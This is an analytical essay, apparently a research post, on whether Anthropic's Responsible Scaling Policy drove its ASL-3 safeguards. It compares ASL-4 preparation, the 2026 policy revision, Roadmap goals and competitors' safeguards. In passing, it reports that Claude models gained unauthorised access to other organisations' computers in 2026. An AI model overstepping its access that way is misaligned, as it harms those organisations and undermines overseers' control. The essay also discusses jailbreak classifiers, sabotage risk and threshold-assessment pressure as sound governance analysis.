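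**Researchers' own interests** are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for the classifiers. Anthropic's staff were already working on biological misuse before the policy existed, and research on universal jailbreaks is interesting and publishable. Anthropic might have had a good prototype by 2025 simply because capable people wanted to build one.

Curiosity explains the rest of the work less well, because few researchers would choose to settle customers' requests for exemptions or check what a partner's platform runs. Karnofsky saw this work most closely, and he gives the policy most of the credit for it. He adds that such policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. Personal concern about the danger and the written policy therefore probably worked together at Anthropic. The concern may have been enough to produce the classifiers as research, while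 the policy gave concerned employees the authority to ask other departments for help running them.

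## Comparing cases with a different target, policy or pressure

The remaining test is to compare the ASL-3 work with similar cases that differ in one important way. If such work gets done just as quickly under a weaker policy, or under pressure unrelated to any policy, the RSP probably mattered less than Anthropic thinks. All the available comparisons are imperfect because the cases also differ in other ways.

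| Case | Main difference from the ASL-3 work | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for ASL-4 | A much harder target | Anthropic had barely defined the safeguards, and the deadline was further away |
| The Frontier Safety Roadmap of 2026 | Goals with dates, but no blocked launch if Anthropic misses them | Anthropic picked goals that it thought it could reach |
| Biological safeguards at other developers | A different company with its own policy | Different products, and access to Anthropic's published research |
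| Staff moves after the 2026 incidents | Pressure from things that had already gone wrong | More capable models, and a planned sale of shares to the public |

### A harder target at the same company

The old policy said little about ASL-4, and this had already led to a dispute when Opus 4 launched. Karnofsky says people generally took ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps making the models resistant to jailbreaks by states. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

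Karnofsky says preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work, and its goals seemed daunting and abstract. Anthropic could try long-shot projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could improve its security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He saw no way to meet the requirements in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of new models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

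Here the same company had the same board-approved policy, the same officer in charge and the same threat of a pause in training, yet it did not make the same concentrated effort. The threat is therefore not enough by itself to produce that effort, which counts against a simple version of the forcing-function claim.

But ASL-4 differed from ASL-3 in more than difficulty. By October 2024, Anthropic had criteria for ASL-3 and a public outline of the safeguards it planned to build, so engineers could divide up the work. They had nothing comparable for ASL-4. Karnofsky had also been pushing to replace the policy since February 2025, so anyone who knew that had reason to doubt that the ASL-4 requirements would last long enough to matter.

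The evidence that the target was impossible is also weaker than it first appears. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But GovAI matches the old ASL-4 security standard to SL4, one level lower, and RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach. The case against ASL-4 security rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement of what Anthropic could do in the time available without slowing down.

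### Pressure to judge models below the line

The harder target also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have forced the company to slow down or stop on its own, with little obvious benefit to the public. He says he felt this pressure but does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

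Admitting uncertainty had cost Anthropic much less in May 2025, with its ASL-3 safeguards nearly finished.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from models with misaligned goals. The company published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

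Anthropic therefore did much of the extra work while still maintaining that the model was below the threshold. With Opus 4, it had treated uncertainty as enough to apply the stricter standard. This difference only partly fits Karnofsky's description. AI R&D-4 did not call for a pause, so the heavy burden he associates with the higher thresholds can't explain Anthropic's reluctance here.

### What version 3.0 withdrew

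Anthropic responded to the ASL-4 problem by changing the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

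The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop states is now among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That wording was still in the policy in November 2026. Anthropic does promise to keep the ASL-3 protections and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and cost about the same. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

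Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Changing the structure was the more honest choice, and Anthropic did it much more openly than it made the insider amendment of May 2025.

Even so, version 3.0 is what we would expect if Anthropic tends to fit its requirements to what it can deliver. The company removed a future deadline that it did not expect to meet. It did so well in advance and explained why, which makes the change easier to defend, but it still loosened a requirement, as it had in May 2025. This makes it harder to treat the security amendment as a one-off.

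### Outside views of the change

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would attract a lot of scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report admitting that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

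They worry less about this than some critics do because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The commitment was also always conditional. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

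Williams and Freund of GovAI think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. They value the regular Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

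Zvi is harsher. He thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that this will make future coordination between companies and governments harder. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance. On ASL-3, he accepts that the old policy strengthened safeguards, but only "modestly". He reads the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

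These critics mostly disagree about the value of a promise that a company is unlikely to keep. Williams and Freund think such a promise does little good, but it can change behaviour if staff think the company might keep it. The safety staff who kept asking Nick Joseph about their deadline in 2024 could worry about a pause without being sure it would happen. Karnofsky expects public goals and annoyed managers to create enough of this pressure. The events of late 2026 provide the first evidence on whether they do.

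### A threshold reached without a required pause

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the declaration to a 10 November filing for the company's planned share sale. The threshold is met when AI does so much of the research that capabilities improve twice as fast. GovAI notes that Anthropic had used essentially the same measure for AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security under the old policy.

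In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at below a factor of two. The non-profit METR reviewed that assessment with access to unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

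Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that any current model met the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest release, Anthropic says it doesn't believe that model meets the threshold either, though it is uncertain.

This is roughly what Karnofsky's argument predicts, since a company should find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold once crossing it no longer triggers a pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a strong incentive to stay at 1.97.

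There are other explanations, though. METR had published its review only five days before the filing. A company about to sell shares can also face legal trouble if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. And AI may have sped up Anthropic's research further since July. The declaration therefore supports Karnofsky's claim about incentives but doesn't confirm it.

When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it had not yet completed one of its main plans for this situation, which is to have central records of its AI development by January 2027. The old policy would have required interim measures or a pause if safeguards were missing at this point. Anthropic gave up that requirement in the new policy, which lets it carry on and report on its progress.

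### How the Roadmap goals have turned out

The Frontier Safety Roadmap gives a more direct comparison because its goals are public and have dates, but missing one does not block a launch. Anthropic says it hopes the goals will work as a forcing function, and it cites the ASL-3 protections as proof that this approach can succeed. Anthropic logs each change on the Roadmap and keeps the original wording in its archive of previous goals.

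| Goal | Due date | Result according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects under way |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Broadly met, but with little work on physical security |
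| Prototype for checking which model weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Automated red-teaming that beats the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October 2026 |

In July, Anthropic also said it had met its goal of publishing a roadmap for policymakers. Its next deadline is 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

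This is a fairly good record for goals that nobody can enforce. The best example is the automated attacker, which Anthropic finished almost three months early despite having only moderate confidence that it could build a system that outperformed hundreds of human participants. If the company can do this when no launch depends on it, the threat of a blocked launch may have mattered less for the classifiers than Joseph believed.

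The record also looks better than the facts justify, because Anthropic has not described any goal as missed. The goal on Claude's published principles had several parts, and the company admits that it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped running routine checks on a sample of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a sensible use of staff, but an outsider would probably call the goal partly missed.

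A later decision by Anthropic casts some doubt on the idea of forcing functions. After finishing the report on customers' data, the company began a major project to improve its practices for certain future models. It didn't set a public goal with a date because it thought "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure. If ordinary management is enough for a major safety project in 2026, it could also have been enough for parts of the ASL-3 work.

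However, most of the completed goals were much smaller than ASL-3. One team can produce a report or a prototype, but the ASL-3 classifiers needed people who ran the product, dealt with customers and worked with partners. The most similar Roadmap goal is to improve security across the board, and it isn't due until July 2027.

### Testing "ambitious but achievable"

Karnofsky concludes from these experiences that public goals work best as forcing functions when they are ambitious but achievable, and when reaching them would clearly do good. Resistance to jailbreaks was both ambitious and achievable. On his account, ASL-3 security could be read as an achievable but not very ambitious goal or as an ambitious but unrealistic one, and ASL-4 was out of reach.

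This theory fits all three cases, but it was written after the results were known. If we call a goal achievable because Anthropic achieved it, the theory is circular. Karnofsky himself says that the jailbreak goal *turned out* to be achievable, and nobody could have been sure of that in 2023.

A fair test needs predictions made before the work was done. The Roadmap contains some, since Anthropic states how confident it is about many of its goals. It was highly confident about the report on customers' data and moderately confident about the automated attacker, and it delivered both. For the goal on Claude's principles, it was less confident about using interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) than about the rest. It says interpretability evidence now features in all recent system cards, while the testing of its own arguments fell short.

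These results are consistent with Karnofsky's view but provide little evidence for it. Anthropic no longer sets goals it considers out of reach, so there are no failures to meet such goals to compare with the successes.

The security work of 2025 is a problem for his theory. Even the reading he calls unrealistic seems to have produced useful work, above all the bandwidth limits, though it didn't produce full compliance.

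ASL-3 had clear instructions and a near deadline, and ASL-4 had neither, so these factors explain the difference between them about as well as achievability does. The secure research environment shows how hard these factors are to separate. This goal was specific and had a date, but in May 2026 Anthropic postponed it and moved the people working on it to its broader list of security improvements. That is close to the choice Karnofsky described for ASL-4, where steady improvements were the obvious alternative to a goal that was unlikely to be met. But Anthropic later returned to the project and mostly finished it by the new date.

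Whether a goal is achievable also depends on how long a company is willing to wait. Karnofsky thought that ASL-4 was impossible *without slowing down*. His rule is good advice for choosing goals inside a company that will not slow down much, but it is less useful for deciding whether the company should slow down.

### Biological safeguards at other developers

The most informative comparison would be with a company that had an equally capable model but no policy. The RSP would look unnecessary if that company built similar safeguards at about the same time, and the case for the RSP would be much stronger if it built none.

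A comparable company without a policy like Anthropic's is hard to find. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. GovAI counts eleven other companies with such frameworks by early 2026, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. If Anthropic's policy inspired some of these, comparing Anthropic with its competitors will make the policy's effect look smaller than it was, because the policy partly influenced them too.

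The closest competitor case in time came in July 2025, about two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability. ChatGPT agent is a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, and calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI probably wasn't reacting to the activation itself. Anthropic needed at least nine months to turn a classifier prototype into a working product, and OpenAI would have had to do something similar in two months. But OpenAI could have learned earlier from Anthropic's published plans and research.

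The simplest explanation for the timing is that OpenAI and Anthropic both had worryingly capable models, o3 and Opus 4, within a few months of each other. Any developer that took the danger seriously would have wanted stronger safeguards by mid-2025. But both companies also had written policies that required them to act at about this level of capability, so we can't tell from the timing whether they would have acted without them.

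Anthropic says that "some companies" have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, and counts this as a success of the RSP. It names no companies and gives no dates or reasons, so we can't tell from this claim whether Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta acted because of a policy, a worrying test result or a competitor's example. Meta is also hard to compare when it publishes a model's weights, as it did with its Llama models, because anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters. Missing filters may therefore reflect how Meta releases the model more than what its policy requires.

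### Pressure from incidents

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in 2026, Anthropic said in its 31 August post that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

No account of the ASL-3 work contains a comparable figure for staff reassigned. Based on the public evidence, a few embarrassing incidents caused more staff to be reassigned in a shorter time than the policy is known to have.

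The comparison is a little unfair to the policy. A company has a strong reason to announce how many people it has put on a problem after a public failure, and there was less reason to publish such numbers in 2025. Some of the 150 may also be working on reliability or privacy, which matter to customers but can have little connection to catastrophic risk. Incidents also create pressure only after something has gone wrong, and waiting for one would be a terrible way to prepare for biological weapons. Anthropic built its classifiers before anyone was known to have used Claude to make such a weapon.

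Anthropic went further at the end of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

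Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposes.

This is the clearest public example of Anthropic holding back a model for safety reasons, and it came nine months after the company had withdrawn its promise to do so. Evidently, Anthropic did not need a binding promise to delay a model for this long. The earlier incidents may have made the decision easier, even if they did not directly cause it. The planned share sale, or the threshold that Anthropic had declared met 20 days before, may also have made it easier.

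The delay resembles the first RSP in making training wait for safeguards, which was that policy's central idea. Mathur reports that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before training its next generation of models. Anthropic seems to have found the idea useful again, but this time it chose the timing and the standard itself, and outsiders had no published rule they could have used to demand the delay.
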